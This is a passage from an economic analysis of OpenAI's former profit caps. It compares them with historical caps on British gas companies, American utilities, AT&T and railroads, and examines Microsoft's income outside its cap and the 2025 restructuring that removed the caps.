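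The nonprofit is a stronger safeguard against cost padding than insurance customers who were due a refund, because it controlled OpenAI and would have paid for the padding. Those customers had much less influence, and each would have received little. Refunds for individual policies averaged about $35 per person in 2011, according to Cicala and colleagues.

But the nonprofit's board, like a utility commission, would have had trouble judging which costs were necessary. It could have compared the price of rented computing power with what other suppliers charged, as commissions could with natural gas. It would have found it much harder to decide whether a failed training run was bad luck or bad management, or whether the company needed another thousand engineers. Those questions resemble the ones about coal contracts and reactor outages, and most of the people able to answer them would have worked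 for the company.

Separate caps for each investor would also have helped, because investors still below their caps would have kept objecting to waste after the others stopped. But they would have had no seat on the board.

The prediction has not been tested directly, because OpenAI removed its caps before any investor reached one. A convincing test would need internal records from a time when investors had come to expect their maximum payout. The records would have to show that the company stopped bargaining over prices and questioning budgets, while uncapped rivals continued to do both.

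## Inflating the base and taking profit outside the cap

Over-investment and cost padding change how a company operates, but a company can also get around a profit cap without changing its operations. It can increase the figure to which the cap's percentage or multiple applies, or its owners can take their profit under another name, such as the price of something they sell to the company.

### The British gas dividend limit

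Nineteenth-century British gas companies enlarged the capital base on which their profit cap was calculated. A company normally needed an Act of Parliament before it could dig up streets for its pipes, and the Gasworks Clauses Act 1847 supplied standard terms for those Acts. Unless its own Act set a different limit, a company could pay shareholders at most 10% a year on their paid-up capital, plus any shortfall in earlier dividends. Surplus profit went into a reserve fund. Once the fund was full, customers could ask a court to lower the price of gas.

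The 10% cap applied to the face value of the shares, not their market price. If investors would accept 5% a year, they would pay £200 for a £100 share that reliably paid £10. A company that needed £100,000 for a new gasworks could therefore raise it in two ways.

| | New shares | Money raised | Extra dividends allowed per year | Gain to existing shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to the public at £200 | 500 | £100,000 | £5,000 | None |
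| Sale to existing shareholders at £100 | 1,000 | £100,000 | £10,000 | £100,000 |

Companies often chose the second option. In this example, existing shareholders pay £100,000 for shares worth £200,000, and customers have to fund twice as much in dividends, although no dividend exceeds 10%. The shareholders gain even if the company doesn't need the gasworks.

In the 1870s Parliament began requiring gas companies to sell new shares by auction or tender. Under these "auction clauses", anything a buyer paid above face value went into the company's works but earned no dividend. Bidders pushed the price up until the shares paid only about what investors required, so existing shareholders had nothing to gain from an unnecessary issue. (Parliament also began replacing the fixed limit with a sliding scale, which tied dividends to the price of gas.)

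OpenAI's lifetime caps had a similar weakness, because a needlessly high multiple favored new investors at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI could have used the equivalent of an auction clause by selling stakes to whoever accepted the lowest multiple, instead of negotiating each cap privately.

### Running costs booked as capital

A modern utility can enlarge its rate base by recording a running cost as an investment. Fuel is clearly a running cost and a new transformer is clearly an investment, but many expenses fall in between, such as replacing parts of old power lines or paying managers who divide their time between maintenance and construction. Accounting rules leave the utility some discretion over how to record these expenses.

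Suppose a utility spends $100 million on work of this kind, its investors require a 7% return and the regulator allows 10%. If the utility records the work as a running cost, customers repay the $100 million and the owners earn nothing on it. If it records the same work as an investment and writes it off evenly over 20 years, customers repay the $100 million and also pay a 10% return each year on the part not yet written off. Those returns total $105 million, which is $31.5 million more than investors required.

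Recording the work as capital also raises profit between rate cases, because only a twentieth of the cost counts against the first year's earnings.

Capitalizing a cost is often right, because customers in year 15 benefit from work that lasts 20 years and it is fair that they pay for some of it. Utilities abuse the practice when they capitalize costs that have little to do with building anything. In 2022, auditors at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission criticized how FirstEnergy, a utility group based in Ohio, had assigned corporate support costs to its capital accounts. FirstEnergy reclassified about $195 million of transmission assets as operating expenses.

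This wouldn't have raised OpenAI's caps, which depended on what investors contributed. But if an investor contributes computing time instead of cash, someone has to decide what it is worth, and its list price may be far above what anyone would pay. According to a 2016 Microsoft slide deck that GeekWire found in court filings, Amazon had supplied OpenAI with $50 million in computing for $10 million in committed funds. Under a cap of seven times the investment, an investor could receive up to $350 million if that computing were valued at $50 million, but only $70 million if it were valued at $10 million.

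Semafor reported in November 2023 that a significant part of Microsoft's $10 billion investment took the form of cloud computing. OpenAI has not published how it valued that computing when it set Microsoft's cap.

### AT&T and Western Electric

An affiliate transaction is a sale between a capped company and a business that shares its owners or investors. A famous American example involved AT&T, whose Bell System provided most of the country's telephone service until 1984. AT&T owned local telephone companies, whose profits state commissions capped. It also owned Western Electric, the manufacturer that supplied most of their equipment, but the commissions could not cap Western Electric's profits.

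Suppose Western Electric makes a switchboard for $100 million, including a normal profit, and sells it to a local company for $130 million. AT&T has only moved the extra $30 million from one subsidiary to another, but the local company adds the full $130 million to its rate base. If it writes the switchboard off over 20 years and earns an allowed return of 10%, its customers pay an extra $30 million in depreciation and $31.5 million in returns.

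This goes beyond the incentive that Averch and Johnson described. The company in their model buys too much capital, but *Behavior of a Vertically Integrated Firm Subject to Dual Regulatory Constraints* (Oliver, 1979) points out that it still wants to pay as little as possible for each piece. Overpaying makes sense when the company and the seller have the same owner.

AT&T also charged its local companies a percentage of their revenue in return for telephone instruments and various services. When Missouri's commission set Southwestern Bell's rates, it disallowed more than half of this fee, then 4.5%. In 1923 the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the company. The majority wrote that a commission was not the company's financial manager and could not reject such an expense unless the company's directors had abused their discretion.

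The Court was less trusting in *Smith v. Illinois Bell Telephone Co.* (1930), a dispute over Chicago telephone rates. Illinois Bell defended Western Electric's prices by showing that they compared well with those of other manufacturers. The justices did not think this was enough, because Western Electric's position within the Bell System gave it special advantages. They sent the case back to the lower court to find out how much profit Western Electric made on its sales to the Bell companies and what it cost AT&T to provide the services covered by its percentage fee.

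Regulators could therefore check an affiliate's prices against market prices or against the affiliate's costs. A market comparison is unreliable when the affiliate dominates the market, as Western Electric did. A cost comparison requires dividing a large factory's expenses among all its products, and even then, a high profit may only mean that the factory is efficient. When the Chicago case returned to the Supreme Court in 1934, Illinois Bell lost mainly because it had charged customers too much for depreciation.

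Oliver modeled the market comparison mathematically, using a capped telephone company that buys all its equipment from an affiliate. The affiliate may not charge the company more than it charges other customers. This rule does not generally remove the company's incentive to own its supplier, and it gives the supplier a reason to charge its other customers more.

Suppose the supplier makes switchboards for $0.8 million each and sells them for $1 million each, 900 to its sister company and 100 to outsiders. If it raises the price to $1.1 million and loses 40 of the outside sales, its profit from outsiders falls from $20 million to $18 million. But it can charge its sister company $90 million more, which the sister company can add to its rate base. Oliver looked informally for signs of such behavior in the Canadian telephone industry and found some support for the model.

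In 1949 the U.S. Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, arguing in part that Western Electric's prices undermined the regulation of telephone rates. A 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric. In 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which could then buy equipment from anyone.

### What Microsoft earned outside the cap

Microsoft, like Western Electric, supplied a company whose profit payments were capped. It was OpenAI's largest investor, and its 2019 deal also gave it the exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing. In her July 2019 email about the profit cap, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, considered the cap larger than 90% of public companies. According to GeekWire, she also expected that if OpenAI succeeded, revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, would far exceed any capped return on the investment.

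Microsoft also received a share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20%, and sold products built on OpenAI's technology, such as its Copilot assistants. None of this income counted toward the $92 billion cap on its equity return.

The best figures for the revenue share come from leaked documents that the writer Ed Zitron obtained. His article *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share* reports that Microsoft received $493.8 million for 2024 and $865.9 million for the first nine months of 2025. These amounts are too low for a 20% share. For 2024, 20% of OpenAI's $3.7 billion revenue would be $740 million.

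Windows Report's *Here’s How Much Microsoft is Reportedly Earning from OpenAI Investment* cites an anonymous source who told TechCrunch that the leaked figures were what remained after subtracting the share of Bing and OpenAI model sales revenue that Microsoft owed OpenAI. That could account for the difference in 2024, but it fits 2025 less well. OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025, so Microsoft's 20% share would have been $860 million, about $405 million more than the leaked figure. Yet OpenAI's audited accounts record only $303 million from Microsoft for the whole year. The two sets of documents may define the payments differently, or the 20% may not have applied to all of OpenAI's revenue.

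Microsoft's income from computing was much larger. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) describes OpenAI's audited accounts, which show $17.2 billion in expenses to Microsoft in 2025. OpenAI recorded $10.6 billion of this as research and development, probably for training models, and $6.0 billion as the cost of producing its revenue. These expenses made up half of OpenAI's total costs and exceeded its revenue of $13.1 billion.

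| Period | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Revenue share, probably net | $0.5bn |
| January to September 2025 | Revenue share, probably net | $0.9bn |
| 2025 | All of OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft | $17.2bn |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | All of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI | $24.1bn |

The last figure, $24.1 billion, comes from Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026, which lists OpenAI as a related party. It includes the revenue share. It is about twice the $11.9 billion that Microsoft had paid into OpenAI by then, and about a quarter of the $92 billion cap. But the cap limited profit, and the $24.1 billion is revenue that Microsoft had to pay for data centers, chips and electricity to earn.

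On October 28, 2025, the day the profit caps ended, OpenAI (2025) announced that it had contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. The revenue share would continue until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had built AGI, with payments spread over a longer period.

OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated in April 2026. According to Outlook Business, OpenAI will pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a maximum, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share in return. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) gives the maximum as $38 billion, based on one unnamed person. At a rate of 20%, OpenAI would reach that maximum after $190 billion in revenue.

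The Information put OpenAI's saving from the new deal at $97 billion. If the whole saving comes from the limit on the revenue share, Microsoft would otherwise have received about $135 billion from that share, more than the original cap on its equity return.

### How a revenue share affects the surplus

The share of revenue that OpenAI owed resembles the percentage fee that AT&T charged its local companies. OpenAI owed this share even while losing money, and had to pay it before distributing anything to its investors or the nonprofit.

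Suppose, as in the earlier example, that OpenAI's lifetime revenue is $3 trillion, its costs are $2 trillion and the nonprofit receives about $740 billion. If OpenAI also had to pay Microsoft 20% of that revenue, Microsoft would collect $600 billion, and the profit would fall from $1 trillion to $400 billion. Every investor would still receive its full capped return, so the nonprofit would bear the entire loss and receive about $140 billion. If Microsoft's revenue share were limited to $38 billion, the nonprofit would lose only $38 billion.

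In this example, Microsoft receives more than six times the $92 billion without ever exceeding its equity cap, because the cap limited only what it could earn from OpenAI as an investor.

### Who gains from an overcharge

Whether Microsoft used its other income to get around the cap is a separate question, because an investor that also supplies a company can gain from overcharging it even without a cap. If Microsoft overcharged OpenAI by a dollar for computing, it would gain that dollar as a supplier and lose part of it as an investor. How much it lost would depend on how much profit OpenAI eventually distributes.

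| Profit OpenAI distributes over its lifetime | Microsoft's loss as an investor | Net gain from a $1 overcharge |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $17bn | 75 cents | 25 cents |
| $17bn to $205bn | 49 cents | 51 cents |
| More than $205bn | Nothing | $1 |

The cap explains only the last row. Below the cap, Microsoft gains from overcharging because other people own part of the profit. Microsoft still has this incentive now that the cap has ended, because with an uncapped stake of about 25% it would keep about 75 cents of each dollar it overcharged.

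AT&T, by contrast, owned almost all of both Western Electric and Illinois Bell, so without regulation it would have gained nothing by moving a dollar from one to the other. High equipment prices in the Bell System are therefore stronger evidence of an attempt to get around a profit cap than high computing prices at OpenAI would be.

The two cases also differ in who was buying. Illinois Bell's managers worked for the company that owned the seller, while OpenAI's nonprofit, other investors and employees all stood to lose from high prices. But OpenAI had promised its cloud business to Microsoft and needed Microsoft's approval for major decisions. Michael Wetter, the Microsoft executive who testified about those approval rights, acknowledged that Microsoft had at one point contributed 98% of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit arm, though according to GeekWire he also said Microsoft had never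 rejected a request.

### Scarce computing and risk

The innocent explanation for Microsoft's income is that OpenAI needed enormous amounts of computing and paid the market price for it. Microsoft wanted proper payment for computing long before there was a cap. In August 2017, OpenAI asked it for computing power to train a program to play the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, told Satya Nadella that the cost made the deal a "non-starter" and that he would not "take a complete bath" on it, and OpenAI went to Google instead.

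Microsoft also had to spend a great deal before it earned anything. Wetter testified that it had built Azure infrastructure before it could provide services to OpenAI, as Metz, Ford and Mekelburg reported for Bloomberg News. He put Microsoft's total spending on the partnership, including its investment and the cost of hosting OpenAI's computing, at more than $100 billion by June 2026. By March 2025, the partnership had brought Microsoft about $9.5 billion in direct revenue.

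These figures show that Microsoft took a large risk on one unprofitable company. If OpenAI had failed, Microsoft might have had trouble filling the data centers at the same price. Microsoft didn't necessarily lose money, since data centers last for years and can serve other customers.

Risk could justify the revenue share too, because 20% of OpenAI's revenue would have been worth little if its products had failed. Nadella told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that the investments had worked out well "because we took the risk", according to Bloomberg Law. But the capped return was already meant to reward Microsoft for the risk of its $13 billion investment, so the revenue share would have to reward a separate risk, such as building data centers for a customer that might not be able to pay. The revenue share might also have been fair if Microsoft took it in return for charging OpenAI less than the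 market price for Azure.

Investors can also be suppliers to companies that don't cap returns. Amazon and Google, for example, have invested in Anthropic and sell it computing. Income from a supply contract is therefore weak evidence that an investor is avoiding a cap.

### Evidence that could settle the question

The most useful evidence would be the prices in the Azure contracts. An investigator could compare them with what Amazon, Google or Oracle would have charged at the time for the same chips and contract length. If Microsoft charged much more, and OpenAI could not leave because of its exclusive agreement, the excess would look like profit taken outside the cap.

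A comparison with Azure's other customers would be less reliable. The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI business is booming* cites a Bloomberg estimate that OpenAI accounts for around 70% of Microsoft's AI sales. That leaves few customers of similar size, and Oliver's model suggests that a supplier so dependent on one affiliated buyer might raise its prices for everyone else.

An investigator could also apply the test from *Smith v. Illinois Bell* by asking how much profit Microsoft made on its sales to OpenAI. Microsoft doesn't disclose this (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI But Keeps Profit Margins Hidden From Investors*). Its cloud business as a whole had a gross margin of 66% in the year to June 2026, but that figure includes office software and many other products. The fair comparison would be with the margin on AI computing sold to other young companies that might fail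 to pay.

High prices or margins would show that Microsoft had a favorable deal, but not that the cap was the reason. Showing that would require records of the 2019, 2021 and 2023 negotiations. The records might show that Microsoft accepted a lower cap in exchange for a larger revenue share, or that it asked for better supply terms as its cap began to look more restrictive.

Hood's email doesn't show this. She expected Azure to earn more than the investment, but she also thought the cap was hardly constraining, so she had little reason to avoid it. By 2023 Microsoft had more reason to avoid the cap, because its multiple was much lower and ChatGPT had made a very large profit more plausible. Records from that year would therefore be more revealing than those from 2019.

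The April 2026 deal is weak evidence that Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue had been making up for the cap on its equity return. The two companies reportedly limited that revenue share six months after the equity return became unlimited. But OpenAI had another reason to want the limit. Reuters reported that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and limiting its payments to Microsoft would make those shares more attractive. In return, Microsoft no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

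## Why caps are lifted

Investors who expect to hit a profit cap can also press for its removal. The more a company is likely to earn above its cap, the more its investors gain if the cap is removed. The pressure to remove a cap is therefore greatest just as the cap starts to produce a surplus for the public. A cap will last only if someone who gains nothing from its removal can block it.

### What removal is worth

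Take the investor from an earlier example, who put in $10 million for 5% of the profit and can receive at most $100 million. Removing the cap is worth:

Gain = (5% × lifetime profit) − $100 million, or zero if that is negative

The investor gains nothing from lifting the cap if the company distributes $2 billion or less, but gains $900 million if it distributes $20 billion. In the second case, the investor could spend heavily on lawyers, or give up valuable rights in exchange for lifting the cap, and still profit.

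When a cap is lifted, investors gain at the expense of whoever was due to receive the surplus, unless the company earns more without the cap. For example, if removing the cap would raise lifetime profit from $4 billion to $6 billion, investors and a nonprofit could split the extra $2 billion and both be better off. Whether the nonprofit loses therefore depends on what it received in exchange and how much the company needed the change.

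### The railroad recapture clause

Congress put a similar limit on American railroads in the Transportation Act of 1920. Two railroads that connected the same cities had to charge about the same for the traffic they competed for, so rates high enough to keep the weaker one running could make the stronger one rich. Congress told the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, to set rates that would give the railroads a fair return as a group. The act's recapture clause required the most profitable railroads to give back part of what they earned.

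A railroad owed the Commission half of any operating income above 6% of the value of its property. A railroad with $10 million of property that earned $900,000 was $300,000 over the limit, so it paid $150,000. The Commission could lend this money to other railroads or use it to buy equipment for them to lease. The railroad put the other $150,000 into its own reserve, which it could draw on for dividends, interest and rent in years when it earned less than 6%. Once the reserve reached 5% of the property's value, the railroad could spend its half of the excess as it liked. The clause therefore worked more like a 50% tax on high profits than a strict cap.

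The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the clause in *Dayton-Goose Creek Ry. Co. v. ICC* (1924). The Court ruled that a railroad held its excess income as a trustee for the government, so it never owned the money and could not claim that the government had taken its property. The Court also ruled that the Constitution did not entitle a railroad to more than a fair return. The railroad in this case would have kept about 8% of the value of its property after paying the government, so it must have earned about 10%.

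The Court also said that neither the railroads nor their customers had a fair claim to the recaptured money. This helped the government in court, because it could then spend the money on weaker railroads. But it also meant that no group of customers had a refund to gain by defending the clause.

### The dispute over value

Since the limit was a percentage of the property's value, a railroad could escape it by showing that its property was worth more. In the example above, a valuation of $15 million instead of $10 million would have made $900,000 exactly 6%, and the railroad would have owed nothing.

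The test case concerned the St. Louis & O'Fallon, a coal railroad in Illinois with nine miles of main line. The Commission valued it at $997,236 for 1923, so any income above about $60,000 that year counted as excess. Most of the railroad dated from before mid-1914, and the Commission valued that part at 1914 prices. Building costs had risen sharply since then, and the company argued that the Commission had to consider the current cost of building the railroad.

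In *St. Louis & O'Fallon Railway Company v. United States* (1929), the Supreme Court agreed with the company and annulled the Commission's order. Congress had told the Commission to consider every element of value that the law recognized for setting rates, and current building costs were one of them. The Court did not say how much weight those costs deserved. Justice Brandeis dissented, arguing that Congress had let the Commission decide how much such evidence proved in each case.

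Time reported that the vote was five to three and that profits on $11 billion of railroad value depended on the issue. At 6%, an extra $11 billion in valuations would have let railroads earn up to $660 million more a year before they owed anything.

The Commission collected little under the clause. It opened its investigation of the O'Fallon's 1920–1923 income in 1924 and had to start again five years later. Railroads could also benefit from delay, because the Court ruled that a company with good grounds for denying it had excess income owed no interest until a court finally settled the matter. A railroad that put off a $150,000 payment for nine years could have earned about $103,000 by investing it at 6%.

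### The repeal of 1933

A House committee held hearings on repealing the clause in early 1932, according to the catalog record of *Railroad Legislation* (1932). By then the Depression had wiped out most of the profits the clause was meant to share. The annual report of the Interstate Commerce Commission (1933) shows that the operating income of the largest railroads fell from $1,252 million in 1929 to $326 million in 1932. About a sixth of the country's track belonged to companies that were in receivership or reorganizing. Most railroads could now borrow only from the government.

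Congress retroactively repealed the clause in June 1933 through the *Emergency Railroad Transportation Act, 1933*. The Act canceled what railroads still owed under the clause and ended all pending cases. The Treasury had to return the money in the fund to the railroads that had paid it.

This history only partly supports the idea that caps disappear when they begin to bind. Few railroads were earning 6% in 1933, so the clause would have taken little that year. But the successful ones still faced claims from the 1920s, and canceling those claims saved them money regardless of their current earnings. Repeal also seemed likely to cost the public little, since nobody could expect much excess income soon.

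Congress dropped the clause even though it had no financial stake in the railroads' profits. An independent enforcer can still give up a cap if the industry is in trouble and the surplus seems far away. However, Congress kept control of prices. In the same Act, it required the Commission to keep setting reasonable rates, considering both the railroads' need for revenue and the public's need for cheap service.

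### The pressure on OpenAI's caps

OpenAI removed its caps when it was growing fast and needed a lot of money. Investors in 2024 and 2025 made much of their funding conditional on a new structure. Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, reports that OpenAI would have had to pay back $26.6 billion if it hadn't restructured. When the restructuring went through, the Japanese investment group SoftBank approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment.

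OpenAI's first plan, announced in December 2024, would have ended both the caps and the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would have run the business, while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Former employees, legal scholars and nonprofit groups objected, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, began negotiating with the company. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control but that the caps would still be removed.

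Sam Altman explained why OpenAI was lifting its profit cap in a letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published. He wrote that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as if there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did in a world of "many great AGI companies". He also wrote that supplying AI to everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and eventually perhaps trillions. Fortune (2025) reported that he also expected easier access to capital to help OpenAI buy other companies.

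Competition is a better argument for removing caps from new investments than from old ones. An investor who can buy uncapped shares in Anthropic will want a good reason to accept a cap at OpenAI. But competition also makes any one company less likely to earn hundreds of billions of dollars. If OpenAI's investors were unlikely to reach their caps, keeping the caps would have cost them little. Obsolete argues that nobody would have fought so hard over the caps unless they saw a real chance of reaching them.

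OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent, because Microsoft had approval rights over changes to OpenAI's structure. Microsoft consented in October 2025 and exchanged its capped claim for a stake of about 27%, worth about $135 billion. It also got access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including models developed after OpenAI reaches AGI, which its earlier license had excluded. According to Fortune, the deal lifted a restriction on OpenAI's fundraising that dated from the 2019 partnership. At least some of OpenAI's difficulty in raising money therefore came from Microsoft's rights rather than the caps.

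Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that Microsoft, which ended up with 27% of OpenAI, insisted on a larger stake than the nonprofit's 26%. OpenAI's announcement put Microsoft's earlier share at 32.5%. If that figure left out the nonprofit's stake, giving the nonprofit 26% should have reduced Microsoft's share to 24%, and the extra three points were worth about $15 billion. But the 32.5% also left out OpenAI's recent fundraising, so the sale of shares to new investors might explain the drop to 27%.

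### The terms of October 2025

The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, valued that stake at about $130 billion. The Foundation will receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not published the formula for these extra shares. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that they could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI's value reaches $5 trillion.

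Neither attorney general went to court to stop the deal, but both set conditions. Most of them concern control:

- The Foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model.
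- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board.
- The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in control or mission.

Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, considers these terms a substantial improvement on the first plan, partly because the attorneys general can take OpenAI to court if it ignores them. Mowshowitz is also reasonably happy with the terms on control. But none of the terms restored any of the caps, and the nonprofit gave up its entire claim to the surplus. Much of the press still described the final deal as a victory for the nonprofit, because the first plan had threatened to remove its control altogether.

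### Surplus or shares

Whether the Foundation made a good trade depends mainly on how much money OpenAI will make. Let V be the company's value, treated as a sum of money that it will pay out, and let C be the total that investors and employees could receive under their caps. Then:

Surplus under the caps = V − C (or zero, if C is larger)

Value of a 26% stake = 0.26 × V

The Foundation's shares and the old surplus are worth the same when V = C ÷ 0.74, which is about $368 billion if C is $272 billion, as Matt Levine estimates. The Foundation is better off with shares if V is below that, and would have been better off with the old surplus if V is above it.

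The result changes a great deal if the caps were rising. Microsoft's was due to grow by 20% a year from 2025, but it is unclear whether the others were too. If all of them had grown at that rate for five years, C would have reached about $677 billion, and the company would have to be worth about $915 billion for the surplus to be worth more.

| Company's value | Surplus, fixed caps | Surplus after five 20% increases | 26% stake |
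|---|---|---|---|
| $200bn | Nothing | Nothing | $52bn |
| $368bn | $96bn | Nothing | $96bn |
| $500bn | $228bn | Nothing | $130bn |
| $915bn | $643bn | $238bn | $238bn |
| $5,000bn | $4,728bn | $4,323bn | $1,300bn |

At the $500 billion valuation of October 2025, the Foundation gave up a surplus of $228 billion for shares worth $130 billion, a loss of $98 billion. But if every cap had been rising and the company's value had stayed the same, two yearly increases would have reduced the surplus to less than the value of the shares.

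The most important of several simplifications in these figures is that they treat the company's value as certain. Suppose OpenAI is worth $200 billion because it has a 10% chance of paying out $2 trillion and a 90% chance of paying out nothing. A 26% stake is then worth $52 billion on average, while the surplus is worth about $173 billion, even though $200 billion is far below the break-even point. The more OpenAI's value depends on a small chance of a very large payout, the more the Foundation gave up.

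The break-even point also depends on when OpenAI pays. A fixed claim of $272 billion that OpenAI pays in ten years is worth about $105 billion today at a discount rate of 10%. That would lower the break-even point to about $142 billion in today's money. Caps that rise by 20% a year raise the break-even point instead, because they grow faster than the discount rate.

Levine's estimate may also be too low. Mowshowitz thinks it is, and points out that OpenAI has raised more money since. If later investors had received capped claims for another $100 billion, the break-even point would have been about $503 billion, almost exactly what the company was worth at the time of the exchange.

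Finally, the calculation leaves out the Foundation's right to extra shares. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 this right was worth $26.8 billion and the Foundation's equity $140.2 billion. If the equity was still 26% of the company, OpenAI was worth about $539 billion, and the surplus over fixed caps would have been about $267 billion, about $100 billion more than the Foundation's equity and this right combined.

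### The case against the exchange

Mowshowitz calls the exchange possibly the largest theft in human history. He estimates that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion and thinks a figure above $500 billion is plausible. In the simple calculation with fixed caps, the company would have to be worth about $705 billion for the nonprofit to lose $250 billion, and about $1.04 trillion for it to lose $500 billion. OpenAI was worth less than either amount in October 2025, so his estimates depend on the small chance of enormous profits, which the simple calculation leaves out.

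The Midas Project, a watchdog group quoted by both Mowshowitz and Obsolete, argues that OpenAI may have handed more of the public's money to private investors than any charity ever has. Critics also cite Altman's own words from 2020, which appear in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. He said that a successful OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning practically everything that anyone could ever produce, and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

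The best argument against lifting the caps on OpenAI's existing investors is that the company could have kept them and sold uncapped shares to new investors, even if new investors would not accept a cap. Mowshowitz, who makes this argument, also doubts that existing investors would have asked for their money back. Those who had bought in when OpenAI was worth less than $200 billion would have been giving up stakes in a company now worth $500 billion.

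SoftBank's $22.5 billion is harder to dismiss because SoftBank had not yet paid it and could have kept it. Keeping the old caps would also have required Microsoft's agreement, because Microsoft could block any other change to the structure until it got something in return.

### The case for the exchange

OpenAI makes two main arguments for the exchange. The first is that the nonprofit gets money sooner. Under the caps, the nonprofit would be paid last, and OpenAI could reinvest its profit until it had built AGI. Taylor writes that the Foundation now has a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives". If the money is meant to help society prepare for AGI, $130 billion beforehand could do more good than a much larger sum afterwards. The Foundation has promised an initial $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience" (protection against the risks of AI).

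The Foundation has spent little so far. EconoTimes reports grants of about $41 million in 2025, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 the Foundation held at the end of the year. It received its shares only in late October, so 2025 is too early to judge it by. But the shares are in a private company, and getting them early helps only if the Foundation sells them or borrows against them.

The second argument is that OpenAI could not have raised enough capital with its old structure. In a letter that Obsolete obtained, the company told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest in its recent funding rounds because of its nonprofit governance. If that is right, the investors who valued OpenAI at $500 billion already expected the structure to change, and that valuation is the wrong basis for measuring the surplus under the old structure.

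If OpenAI had kept its fixed caps and been worth $402 billion, the surplus above the caps would have been $130 billion, the same as the Foundation's stake. On these figures, the exchange paid off for the Foundation if keeping the caps would have reduced OpenAI's value by about a fifth or more, from $500 billion to $402 billion or less. This is quite possible, because OpenAI needed outside money to buy its computers. A reader of Mowshowitz's article went further and argued that without a change in governance, all of OpenAI would have been worth less than the nonprofit's 26% stake.

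Obsolete quotes Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, as saying that a cap of 100 times the investment doesn't really limit OpenAI's ability to raise funds. But only the first investors had a cap that high, and the lower caps offered later would have put off more investors.

The available evidence does not show how much the caps themselves hurt OpenAI's fundraising. In its letter to California, OpenAI blames the nonprofit's governance, and an investor might accept a distant limit on returns but object to a board that can fire the chief executive. Microsoft accepted a cap when it invested billions of dollars in 2019 and 2023, so caps did not deter everyone, but much of the funding in 2024 and 2025 depended on a new structure. The best evidence would be offers from the same investor for capped and uncapped stakes at the same time, but OpenAI has not published any.

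### Musk's lawsuit and the planned share sale

Elon Musk's lawsuit was the last major attempt to have a court undo the restructuring. Musk accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the nonprofit's mission for commercial gain and sought $150 billion. In May 2026, a nine-member jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case. The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises or whether the nonprofit had received a fair price.

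OpenAI has since filed initial paperwork to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could reach $1 trillion. At that valuation, a 26% stake would be worth $260 billion, before allowing for any new shares, and the surplus over fixed caps would have been worth $728 billion. A sale would make the caps very hard to restore, because thousands of new shareholders would have paid for uncapped returns.

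Opponents have turned to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees share sales. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, want the commission to delay OpenAI's share sale or attach conditions to it until the company fully discloses the risks of its structure. They belong to a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations. They report that California's attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

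### Who could have refused

OpenAI's nonprofit board had a job similar to a utility commission's, but it was much less able to keep a cap in place.

| | Utility commission | OpenAI's nonprofit board |
|---|---|---|
| Source of its power | State law | OpenAI's own agreements, backed by charity law |
| Who chooses its members | Governor or voters | Mostly the board itself |
| Financial stake in the company | None | The nonprofit's main asset |
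| What the company can do about an unwelcome decision | Appeal to a court | Lose staff and funding that the nonprofit also depends on |
| Who can end the cap | Lawmakers | The board and the investors |

A utility that dislikes its allowed return still has to serve its customers, and it can't move its power lines to another state. It can sue, but the courts protect it only from an unfairly low return. A commission can be too generous, as the high returns on equity in American rate cases suggest, but it can't remove the cap in exchange for shares in the utility.

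OpenAI's board could make such a deal. The nonprofit had a clear reason to refuse, since it stood to lose the surplus, but its wealth depended on a company that needed money from the investors who wanted the caps gone. The failed attempt to fire Altman in 2023 had already shown how little the board could do if staff and investors resisted.

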